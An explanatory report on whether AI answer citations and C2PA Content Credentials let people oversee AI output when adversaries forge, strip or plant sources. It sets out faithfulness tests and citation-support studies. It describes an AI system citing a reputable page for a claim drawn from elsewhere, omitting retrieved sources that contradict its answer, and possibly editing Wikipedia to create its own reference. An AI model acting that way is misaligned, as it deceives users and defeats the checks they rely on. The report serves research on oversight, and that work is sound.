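# Whether provenance displays can serve as an oversight channel when adversaries target them

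## What a provenance display shows and what oversight needs from it

A provenance display is anything that shows people where content came from. The two common kinds are the citations in an AI system's answer and the credential icon on a photograph or video, but a quotation printed with its source also counts. Companies and publishers add these displays so that people can check content and, they hope, catch mistakes and deception.

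An *oversight channel* is a way for a person to learn that a system's output is wrong or deceptive in time to act on it. *False reassurance* is an increase in trust that a display causes without giving a good reason for it. The same row of source links can serve as an oversight channel or create false reassurance, and the difference matters most when someone has a motive to forge or hide the sources.

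### A cited answer about a medicine

Suppose a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, asks a chatbot whether grapefruit juice is safe. The answer warns against drinking a lot of it because the juice raises the level of the drug in the blood, and ends with a small numbered link to a consumer page from the US Food and Drug Administration. *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix* lists simvastatin among the affected drugs and explains that the juice can block an enzyme in the small intestine that normally breaks such drugs down. With certain statins, the excess raises the risk of liver and muscle damage.

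Systems that answer in this way mostly use *retrieval-augmented generation*, a design in which a model receives retrieved documents and answers from them, usually with citations. A typical run goes like this:

1. Software searches the web or a private collection for text related to the question.
2. It places the best matches in the model's input, each with a short identifier.
3. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It may draw on the retrieved text, on what it absorbed in training, or on both.
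4. Along the way the model also writes citation markers, each containing one of the identifiers.
5. Software finds the markers, looks up the identifiers and puts links in their place.

Retrieval and citation are separate features. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that standard retrieval-augmented generation does not include references to its sources, so developers have to add them.

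A numbered link is usually text that the model generates along with the rest of the answer, though it looks like a software log of where the sentence came from. In OpenAI's developer guide, for example, the model emits the marker and the identifier, and the developer's code then extracts them. The guide's sample instructions prohibit inventing identifiers. According to xAI's documentation, the model determines when and where to cite. Because citations are generated this way, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) could study the decision to cite in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, as an ordinary choice of next token between an opening square bracket and a full stop. Code can easily reject an identifier that matches nothing in the retrieved set, but that check does not catch a real identifier attached to the wrong sentence.

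Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources that fit it. Schreieder and colleagues found that 18% of the approaches that draw on outside evidence work this way, while 58% retrieve sources first.

### A news photograph with a credential icon

Suppose a photojournalist covers a flood with a camera that signs its files. Editing software adds its own entries to the picture's provenance record, and the newspaper posts the picture on LinkedIn. A small "cr" pin appears in the top left corner of the image. Clicking it shows the tool that made the file and the owner of the certificate used to sign it.

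A signed credential is a record of a file's origin and edits, with a digital signature and a mathematical link to that exact file. Software can use the signature and link to detect later changes to the file or the record, and to identify the certificate used to sign the record.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the main format as an open specification. C2PA calls the signed record a *manifest* and markets the technology to the public as Content Credentials. A *validator* is software that checks a manifest and shows the user the result.

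Most people see much less than the manifest holds. Credentials are invisible by default, according to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from the news industry's technical standards body. To see them, a reader needs a browser extension or a site, such as LinkedIn, that chooses to show the pin. But LinkedIn strips the manifest from the copy it displays, so a reader can't check that copy in an independent validator.

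### Provenance and truth

Both displays show origin, and a true statement of origin can accompany false content. C2PA states that provenance information alone can't establish whether content is accurate. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) agree in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition. They write that validated provenance is "not proof that the content is true" and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, and every entry in the manifest will be correct. Nor does missing provenance make content false, since a bystander's unsigned phone video may show exactly what happened.

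The same gap exists for citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a model can cite a document correctly and still give a wrong answer because the document is wrong.

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) break the reader's task for health answers into separate questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader means to do. The last question is easy to skip. A page about statins and grapefruit may be real and may support a general sentence about statins, but the FDA warns that grapefruit juice does not affect every drug in the categories it lists. Someone who takes a different statin would need a source on that drug.

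Laypeople often can't judge whether a claim is true. Provenance still helps, because they can sometimes judge whether to trust the claim's source on that subject.

### The chain from source to action

According to research on human oversight, effective oversight requires more than visible information. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. On their account, catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, insist that a mere observer is not enough. They set four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to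 reduce the risk. A provenance display can help with the knowledge but does little for the other three.

Joined to the mechanics of citation, these requirements make a chain of six links.

| Link | What it takes in the grapefruit case | One way it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows the right source | The link opens a reliable page on simvastatin | The link opens a juice seller's blog |
| The source supports the claim | The page contains the stated effect on simvastatin | The stated effect belongs to another drug on the page |
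| The source influenced the output | The model drew on that page | The model answered from training and added the link |
| The person looks | The patient opens the link | The patient sees a number and reads on |
| The person notices a fault | The patient compares answer and page | The patient skims, spots "simvastatin" and is satisfied |
| The person can act | The patient asks a pharmacist before the next dose | The patient checks after a week of juice |

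One failed link can undermine all the others. Suppose the chatbot had told the patient that grapefruit juice *lowers* the amount of simvastatin in the blood, and had cited the same FDA page. The page is real and official, the model did use it, and it does say that grapefruit juice can lower the amount of a drug in the blood. But that drug is fexofenadine, an allergy medicine, which the juice affects by a different mechanism. Grapefruit juice raises the amount of simvastatin. Only the second link has failed. The patient could open the page and ring a pharmacist, but has no reason to ring unless they notice that the finding is about a different drug, on a page that names both.

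Citations may also discourage checking. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is laborious, visible citations work as a "stopping cue", a signal that the checking is already done. Their paper is conceptual and does not test this idea. How often people open sources is a separate empirical question.

Researchers often confuse the second and third links, so this report names them separately. *Citation support*, which many papers call citation correctness, means that the cited source contains evidence for the claim. *Citation faithfulness* means that the source supports the claim and also influenced the model's answer. Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalization* for cases where a model reaches an answer without the source and attaches the citation anyway.

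Faithfulness is arguably unnecessary for a single question about juice, but it matters when people use citations to judge the system. Van Dort and Heuss describe a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training data and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is unfaithful, but a patient who follows it comes to no harm. However, someone who has checked ten good citations may conclude that the system works from its sources. If it was answering from training all along, those ten checks are little evidence about the eleventh answer, on a drug that reached the market after training ended. An unfaithful display can also lead the patient to inspect the wrong document, for example by citing FDA when the juice seller's blog drove the answer. Wallat and colleagues stress that faithful and unfaithful citations can look identical on the page, so detecting the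 difference takes experiments on the model.

The same chain applies to the photograph, with small changes. The signature serves as the third link because it ties the record to this file and no other. The second link now connects the record to the caption's claims. A manifest that names a camera and a newspaper doesn't support a caption about which river flooded unless it also records the place. LinkedIn's stripped copy weakens the fourth link, because a reader who wants to look further has only the platform's summary.

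The "person" may not count as an overseer, because Gaube and colleagues reserve the word oversight for people with an assigned role and suitable training. A patient at home has neither. A hospital pharmacist who audits a sample of cited answers every week is closer to what they have in mind, and is much more likely to succeed at the last three links. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Advice to "check the sources" comes close to that when the sources are behind a paywall or require specialist knowledge.

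### Who might want to break the chain

Any of the six links can fail by accident, but an adversary can choose which one fails. An adversary can attack a display in two basic ways. *Forging* means making the display show a false source or history. *Suppression* means removing or withholding a source or credential that the person needs to see. What an adversary can do depends on what they have access to.

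An outsider has no access to the AI system or its display, so they can attack only through a *planted source*, a real page or document in which they have placed a false claim for the system to find and cite. In early 2024, a research team began a harmless demonstration by inventing an eye and skin condition called "bixonimania". Smithsonian Magazine reports that the team controlled only two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a site that hosts studies before peer review. Chatbots later described the disease as real. Anyone who opened the papers could have discovered the hoax, since the lead author's name translates as "lying loser". This single case doesn't show how often planted sources work.

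Planting is hard to catch through a provenance display because the display can be entirely accurate. It shows the page the system used, and a reader who follows the link finds that the page supports the claim. Asking a second chatbot may not help either. Peng and Feng point out that two systems can draw on overlapping sources, though they note that direct evidence of this in consumer health is limited.

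An adversarial publisher or uploader, who handles the file between its maker and its audience, can strip the manifest, alter the picture, or attach a record that gives a false history. Young and colleagues count both passing synthetic media off as authentic and making an authentic picture look synthetic as misattribution. They also describe attacks that overload a validation service so that nobody can check anything for a while, which could start a time-sensitive disinformation campaign.

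Overseers can't infer wrongdoing from a missing credential, because honest people remove credentials too. IPTC explains that C2PA metadata is removable by design, since many legitimate tools discard metadata. It also advises newsrooms to strip incoming credentials and sign again at publication, so that a location or capture time hidden in the metadata cannot endanger a source.

The remaining adversary is the AI system itself, which writes the display that people would use to check it. It can forge by citing a reputable page for a claim that came from somewhere else. It can suppress by leaving out a retrieved document that contradicts its answer. Neither requires anything like intent, since a habit picked up in training would have the same effect on the reader. If the system retrieved both the FDA page and the juice seller's blog but cited only the blog, the patient could open every link in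 the answer and never learn that the system had also retrieved the FDA page.

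## Three views on whether displays can support oversight

Researchers and companies know that adversaries can forge or hide sources, but they disagree about what provenance displays can still do. On the *checkability view*, a display makes content easy to check, so people catch errors they would otherwise miss. On the *reassurance view*, a display mainly raises trust, whether or not anyone checks it, so an attacker gains by forging it. On the *specialist view*, displays suit trained checkers and software better than the general public. Many authors hold parts of more than one view.

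### Checking costs less than researching afresh

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made a detailed early case for the checkability view in *WebGPT*, where they needed a way to train question-answering models. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search, follow links and quote passages. Software recorded each quoted extract with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the collected extracts.

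The references were mainly meant to help the people who judged the answers. Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these preferences to train a second model that scored new answers. If contractors prefer fluent falsehoods, the system learns to produce more of them, so the method depends on contractors getting the facts right. Nakano and colleagues argued that judging an arbitrary claim is very hard and often takes expertise even with a search engine, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague. Judging how well a set of sources supports a claim is much easier, and so is writing clear instructions for that task, which makes different people's judgements more consistent. So they did not ask contractors to do their own research. Contractors counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge.

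Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) took the idea further at DeepMind in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their system, GopherCite, attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer, because a rater can judge a quotation faster than a whole web page. Software ensured that the quotation matched the retrieved page exactly, and human raters judged whether it was enough to establish the whole answer. Raters were told to mark an answer unsupported if they needed any further information. They judged 80% of answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of answers to questions that called for an explanation. These figures don't measure how many errors the quotations helped raters catch.

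The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI answer can be false without looking false.
2. Without a source, a reader must either accept the answer or research the question afresh, which takes time and often expertise.
3. Judging whether a given source supports a claim takes less of both.
4. People check more, and check better, when checking costs less.
5. So a display that names the source lets people catch errors that they would otherwise miss.

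WebGPT's records offer some evidence that judging an answer takes less time than producing one. Contractors took about 15 minutes on average to research and write an answer, and about 10 minutes to compare two referenced answers, or roughly five minutes per answer. This is not a controlled comparison, because the 15 minutes included writing and contractors could usually skip the claim-by-claim annotation when comparing. A quick check can also be unreliable, and Nakano and colleagues found that contractors had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

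The premise that people check more when checking is cheap is harder to support from this work, since the contractors were paid to check. For everyone else, a simple inequality shows what the argument needs. A reader has reason to check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the reader's own estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the fault, *L* is the harm that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. Take the patient who asks about grapefruit juice, with invented numbers. The patient sees a 10% chance of error, would spot an error half the time, and would spend 100 minutes to avoid the harm. A check is then worth 5 minutes. Researching the interaction from scratch might take 15 minutes, so the patient doesn't bother. Reading one linked FDA page takes 4, so the patient does.

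C2PA applies similar reasoning to media. It grew out of two projects that began in 2019. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative with the New York Times and Twitter, partly with the aim of "empowering consumers to make informed decisions about what to trust". The BBC, CBC Radio Canada, Microsoft and the New York Times founded Project Origin to tackle disinformation in digital news. In C2PA's own example, Alice sends her friend Bob a video containing alarming allegations. Bob's software reads the video's credential, confirms that nobody has changed the video since signing, and names the organisation that published it. Without the credential, Bob would have to trace the video back through everyone who had passed it along.

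Under its guiding principles, C2PA offers only a way to verify that provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, and does not judge whether the data is "good" or "bad". C2PA also describes the technology as "not a cure-all for misinformation" and accepts that its effect depends on wide adoption and user awareness.

A defender of the checkability view can add that a display forces an attacker to supply a source. A planted source gives a suspicious reader something to inspect that an uncited lie would not, as the "bixonimania" papers did. This reply is weaker when the source supports the falsehood. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. One answer stated that drinking Red Bull gives you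 wings and accurately quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues therefore present quotation as one tool among several.

### A mark can raise trust without a check

On the reassurance view, a display can lower the reader's estimate of the chance of error, *p*. Suppose seeing an FDA link halves a patient's estimate from 10% to 5%. Checking is then worth only 2.5 minutes of the patient's time, so the patient doesn't open the link, even though it has cut the time needed to check from 15 minutes to 4. This saves the patient some time if the system cites well, but if an attacker chose the source, the patient's estimate has fallen while the real chance of error has risen.

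*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Annette Baier to describe trust as "anti-monitoring". Trusting someone partly means not watching them, as when a customer leaves a car with a trusted mechanic. If citations raise trust, they may therefore reduce the monitoring that oversight depends on. In the paper's experiment, even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

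The argument about attackers rests on three premises: the mark raises trust by itself, few people check what is behind it, and an attacker can obtain a false mark for less than the added trust is worth. If all three hold, people under attack may be worse off with the display than without it. The problem grows as more people trust the mark, because it becomes worth more to a forger. Young and colleagues describe a similar paradox for software that detects AI-generated media. As detectors improve, people trust them more, so the errors that the best detectors still make are the most widely believed and do the most damage.

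Some people who build these displays share the worry. Nakano and colleagues observed that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of the citations. They warned that this could combine with *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to automated systems, and lead people to rely on the answers too much.

C2PA's advice to designers contains the same tension. It tells them to avoid definitive claims about authenticity and to help users reach their own judgements, but it also asks them to "build user confidence" and calls the short summary behind the icon "a confidence signal". In its public explanation, C2PA expects a badge to signal that the file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". It defines authenticity narrowly, as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering, but readers may well take the word to mean that the picture shows what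 really happened. A designer could follow all of this advice and still falsely reassure readers.

Many critics want better displays and object to relying on the current ones too early. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, that C2PA's specifications fail to meet their own security goals. They call C2PA "a promising idea" but object to using it now for high-stakes purposes such as financial disclosures, journalism and legal evidence. They fear that people will trust false content and dismiss genuine content, and that premature adoption could make misinformation worse. They also criticise promotional material that overstates what the technology delivers.

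Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA could become a widely useful tool with repairs such as strict checks for revoked signing certificates, validators that give consistent results, protection for the whole file and independent security audits. These repairs would make forging harder, but they would not make people check the provenance information behind the icon. Even if nobody could forge the icon, people who took it as proof of truth would still be reassured about a staged photograph. Better engineering can answer the objection about premature reliance, but the objection about unchecked trust depends on how people behave.

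### Trained checkers can use weaker evidence

The specialist view starts from the fact that many provenance results are uncertain. Young and colleagues studied files that a publisher protects in three ways. The publisher attaches a C2PA manifest, hides a *watermark* carrying an identifier in the image or sound, and stores a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the content that still matches after small changes. The methods back each other up, so if a website strips the manifest, for example, the watermark can lead a validator to a stored copy.

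They listed 60 combinations of results that a validator might get from the three checks. Only 20 justify high confidence, and in each of these, either the file carries a valid manifest that matches it exactly or its watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. Even this analysis assumed that the publisher had created and signed the media in a secure online service.

In the other 40 combinations, some doubt remains. A watermark may lead to a manifest that no longer matches the file. That suggests an edit, but the mismatch alone can't show whether someone cropped the picture or swapped a face. A fingerprint may match two different pictures. An investigator can look for other evidence after either result, but someone scrolling through social media may take it as conclusive.

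The case that Young and colleagues make for restricting public display can be set out like this:

1. Many provenance results are uncertain.
2. Members of the public may place too much trust in an uncertain result.
3. Attackers can exploit that trust, for instance by getting a real photograph labelled as AI-made.
4. Trained investigators use such a result as one part of a wider analysis, so it can help them without settling the question.
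5. So public tools should show only high-confidence results, and investigators should have access to the weaker ones.

Young and colleagues ask the makers of validation tools to "consider" showing the public only high-confidence results, and to distinguish any weaker results clearly. They still want social media sites to check and display C2PA manifests by default. Their study did not test their concern about the public's misplaced trust, and they leave detailed study of how people respond to these displays to later work.

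Young and colleagues also have a security reason for restricting some tools. They want extra safeguards before anyone makes watermark detectors public, because an attacker who can query one freely may learn from its answers how the watermark works.

Training mainly raises *d*, the chance that a check reveals a fault. With the patient's lowered estimate of 5% and the same 100 minutes at stake, raising *d* from 50% to 90% makes a check worth 4.5 minutes, which is more than the 4 minutes it takes to read the page. A hospital pharmacist may also read the page faster than the patient, and one check of a common answer can protect many patients.

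C2PA also separates audiences. It recommends four levels of detail:

- an icon that indicates the presence and status of a credential
- a short summary, including who signed the file
- the full recorded history
- a forensic tool, typically for journalists, forensic experts or legal teams

C2PA expects ordinary users who want more detail to be able to see at least the full provenance history. Young and colleagues would withhold some results from the public entirely.

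The best early evidence for the checkability view also fits the specialist view. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues hired contractors who generally had at least an undergraduate degree, put them through a paid trial and gave them detailed written instructions. Menick and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' own preferences on at least 85% of a test set. Both groups were much closer to trained checkers than to patients at home. Even so, the WebGPT contractors agreed with one another about which answer was better only 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement.

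Software can take over the mechanical checks, such as matching a quotation to its page or a file to its signed record, but a person still has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

Restricting results to specialists has drawbacks. Specialists are scarce, and a patient may be the only person who ever sees a chatbot's answer. People who distrust the specialists also can't inspect the evidence themselves. Some lawmakers have chosen public access instead. California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, would require AI providers to offer a public detection tool from August 2026 and large platforms to show users provenance data from January 2027. Young and colleagues worry that such rules could lead platforms to display insecure data that someone has manipulated.

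### The factual questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can investigate. One is whether citations reflect what produced the answer. GopherCite writes its answer first and its quotation second, a process that Menick and colleagues express as

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

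The first factor is the probability of the answer given the question and the retrieved documents. The second is the probability of the quotation given that answer. The model has the documents in its input throughout, so the quoted passage may have shaped the answer, but the procedure does not require this, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee it. If post-rationalization is common, the reassurance view becomes more plausible, because readers would be crediting the system with research it had not relied on.

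Oversight also depends on whether people check sources at all, and participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. Low checking rates matter more for a chatbot answer that only one person reads than for a forged photograph that many people see, because one attentive viewer can warn the rest. Paid raters can protect people who never check, because the raters' judgements shape the model during training, but this doesn't help with a source that an attacker plants afterwards. If people often open sources but rarely notice faults, that would support the specialist view most.

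The reassurance view also depends on forging being easy, and the difficulty varies with the display. Forging a signed credential requires a signing certificate that validators accept, or a flaw in the system, while planting a source may require only a web page that a search engine will find. GopherCite had no specific defence against planted sources, since it passed pages from Google Search to the model wherever they came from. An AI system might also create its own source. Nakano and colleagues noted that a model able to submit web forms could edit Wikipedia to make a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behaviour if the model happened to try it. They judged the risk very low for WebGPT because it could not submit forms, but that reason does not apply to agents that can.

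Suppressing provenance information can be easy even where forging it is hard. C2PA offers watermarks and fingerprints as ways to recover a stripped credential. But no comparable method recovers a source that an AI system leaves uncited, unless someone keeps a record of what the system retrieved.

The meaning of a missing mark depends partly on how many honest people use the mark. When asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe", and it does not want a two-tier system in which unsigned media is always less trusted. Young and colleagues expect that people may grow more sceptical of unsigned content as credentials spread, which could hurt witnesses who film human rights abuses without access to signing tools. Under the specialist view, if public tools hide weak results, a blank display could mean either that a file has no provenance or that it has a partial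 match only investigators can see.

Missing citations are also ambiguous, because a system that must quote a short passage may leave a true statement without a source. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher"; supporting it would require a list of every president's occupations.

The views also differ on whether safeguards can survive an attacker who understands them. Young and colleagues expect advanced adversaries, such as nation states, to be able to undermine even state-of-the-art manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. They also point out that keeping a watermarking method private improves its security but makes public verification harder. If safeguards work only while their details stay secret, they will be more useful to trained checkers with privileged access than to the public. Safeguards that still work after their details are published would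 let anyone check, as the checkability view requires. If attackers can defeat both kinds, a trusted mark helps them unless people have some other way to notice the deception.

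## Whether the cited source produced the answer

Readers can open a cited page to check whether it supports the answer. To test faithfulness, which is whether the model used that page to produce the answer, researchers have to change what the model reads and run it again. Far more teams have measured support than faithfulness.

### Support and faithfulness in the Berlin example

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation formally. Let *s* be a statement in the model's answer, and let *A* be the set of documents that the system retrieved. A citation (*s*, *a*) attaches document *a* to the statement. The citation is faithful if:

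1. *a* is in *A*
2. *a* supports *s*
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*

Citation support is condition 2 alone.

In one example, a user asks a system "What is the capital of Germany?" and the system retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 states only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin", which it could also have produced from its training.

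| How the model reached the answer | It cites | Support | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took the answer from document 1 | Document 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It answered from training, then found a document that agreed | Document 1 | Yes | No (post-rationalized) |
| It answered from training, then found a document containing the word "Berlin" | Document 2 | No | No (post-rationalized) |
| The nightlife remark prompted it to answer "Berlin" | Document 2 | No | No, although the document had an influence |

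The last row adapts a case that Wallat and colleagues describe separately, where a document shapes the answer without containing it. A reader who opens document 2 will see at once that it doesn't name a capital, but opening document 1 won't show whether the model used it.

Nobody can observe condition 3 directly, so Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences that researchers can test. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement in another way. And if someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay where it was, provided the answer stays the same. (Deleting the cited document and rerunning is a related check.)

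### How often cited pages support the claim

Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 study of generative search engines is the usual starting point. It found that roughly half of the sentences were fully supported, according to *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). The products have changed a lot since 2023, and newer results vary widely.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research products and used GPT-5 to judge whether each cited page supported the statement it was attached to. In August 2025, the page supported the statement for 79% of citations from GPT-5's deep research mode, 72% from You.com's, 62% from Copilot's and 58% from Perplexity's. For GPT-5 with ordinary web search, the figure was only 31%. (For Gemini, the paper's table gives 50% and its text 40%.) GPT-5's verdicts correlated only moderately with human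 ones, at 0.62, so small differences between products mean little.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. For the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the sentence citing it only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who only glanced at the linked pages would approve most of these citations.

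Support also fell as the agents searched more. Pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims when it was limited to two tool calls, such as searches, 46% with a limit of ten, and 17% with a limit of 150. Support for Claude Opus 4.6's claims fell less, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Their scoring may exaggerate the problem, because they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the model meant it only for the last sentence. Newer models have since replaced both.

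Other benchmarks give higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on the 100 research tasks of *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research product to 94% for Claude with search. Perplexity's research product scored clearly higher than OpenAI's on that benchmark but much lower in the test by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. The products had changed between the two tests, and the questions and scoring were different.

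Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, show how much the method matters, because three teams measured the same product within about a year:

- Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them.
- Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected overviews for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.
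- The AI company Oumi ran its test for the New York Times in late 2025 and again in early 2026. As The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports, the share of correct answers that the linked pages could not verify rose from 37% to 56% after Google moved to a newer model. Accuracy rose over the same period, from 85% to 91%. Google says the study has "serious holes".

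Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Xu and colleagues counted claims and Oumi counted answers, and an answer with a dozen claims can fail on any one of them. In the data from Xu and colleagues, only 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

The teams also differed on which page had to contain the claim. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, so a claim with the wrong link still passed if another cited page supported it. Agnoli and colleagues checked each claim only against the pages cited for it. Their rule is closer to what a reader experiences, because few people would search eight pages to check one sentence.

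Subject matter probably explains less than one might expect. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches concerned sport, but health claims had the highest support rate in their sample, at 95%. That figure comes from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used long, conversational questions, but got similar results when they kept only the shorter ones. The studies also used different software judges. Agnoli and colleagues' judge was stricter than their human coders, so they raised their estimate from a raw 47.1%. Xu and colleagues could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%.

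These figures don't give a single current rate of citation support, but they show that unsupported citations are common in deployed products even without an adversary. For example, Agnoli and colleagues examined an overview responding to a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction.

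### The planting test

Faithfulness needs a different kind of measurement. Wallat and colleagues devised a test that plants a few words in the wrong passage to see whether the citation follows them. A case from Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, shows how it works:

1. **Answer.** The model receives five passages and a question about who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It names Heath Ledger and cites a passage from an article about him.
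2. **Plant.** The researchers copy four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite. This one summarises the plot of a Batman television episode. The Ledger passage stays in place.
3. **Rerun.** The model answers the same question again with the altered set of passages.
4. **Compare.** The researchers find the matching sentence in the new answer and check its citation. The model still names Ledger, but now cites the television episode.

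The planted fragment doesn't answer the question, and the passage that does is still available. If the model chose its citations by meaning, adding the fragment shouldn't change which passage it cites.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to give answers grounded in documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries that Wikipedia can answer. When the researchers planted the text, usually two to four tokens long, in a passage that the model had identified as relevant but not cited, the model cited that passage 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages that the model had already cited for something else and 12% for random passages.

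The paper's headline figure of "up to 57%" therefore comes from the most susceptible of three conditions, in one model on one dataset. It is the share of altered runs in which the planted words attracted a citation, so it doesn't show that 57% of the model's everyday citations are post-rationalized.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 and added a control. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract that possibility:

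attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In their main condition, the words go into a retrieved passage that the model did not cite for the claim. The second term is then zero by design, because removing the words restores the original run. The control matters much more when the words go into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but the rate without planting was 100%, so the high rate does not by itself show post-rationalization.

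Khan and Bhuyan tested four models to find out whether training a model to answer correctly also makes its citations more faithful. The baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with about 7 billion parameters. The other three were search agents that other teams had trained from it by *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in which software compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. The table gives the attributable rate in the main condition.

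| Dataset | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did detectably better than the baseline. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, with a rise of 3.0 percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan say the likely reason is that the reward doesn't depend on the citation, so an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

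The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a fall of that size would have halved the baseline rate, so a large improvement is unlikely but a modest one is still possible. Khan and Bhuyan also stopped the agents from searching and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but the agents were no longer working in the setting they were trained for, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. Training might still improve citations when an agent chooses its own sources.

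### What a moved citation reveals about the model

On Natural Questions, with the words in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved in 57% of the reruns counted by Wallat and colleagues and 14% of those counted by Khan and Bhuyan. The figures differ partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only the reruns in which the model repeated its original statement, about 63% to 70% of the total, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun. If the excluded reruns all counted as failures to move the citation, the 57% would drop to between 36% and 40%, still more than twice Khan and Bhuyan's newer figure.

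The rest of the gap could have several causes. Command R+ is far larger than the Qwen model, and Cohere's procedure has it predict which documents to cite before it writes the answer. Command R+ can also attach several documents to one statement, so a planted passage could be cited alongside the original source. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so the gap doesn't show that models became four times more faithful between the two studies. Khan and Bhuyan's own results for a single model ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% across datasets, which is another reason not to treat any of these numbers as a fixed property of a model.

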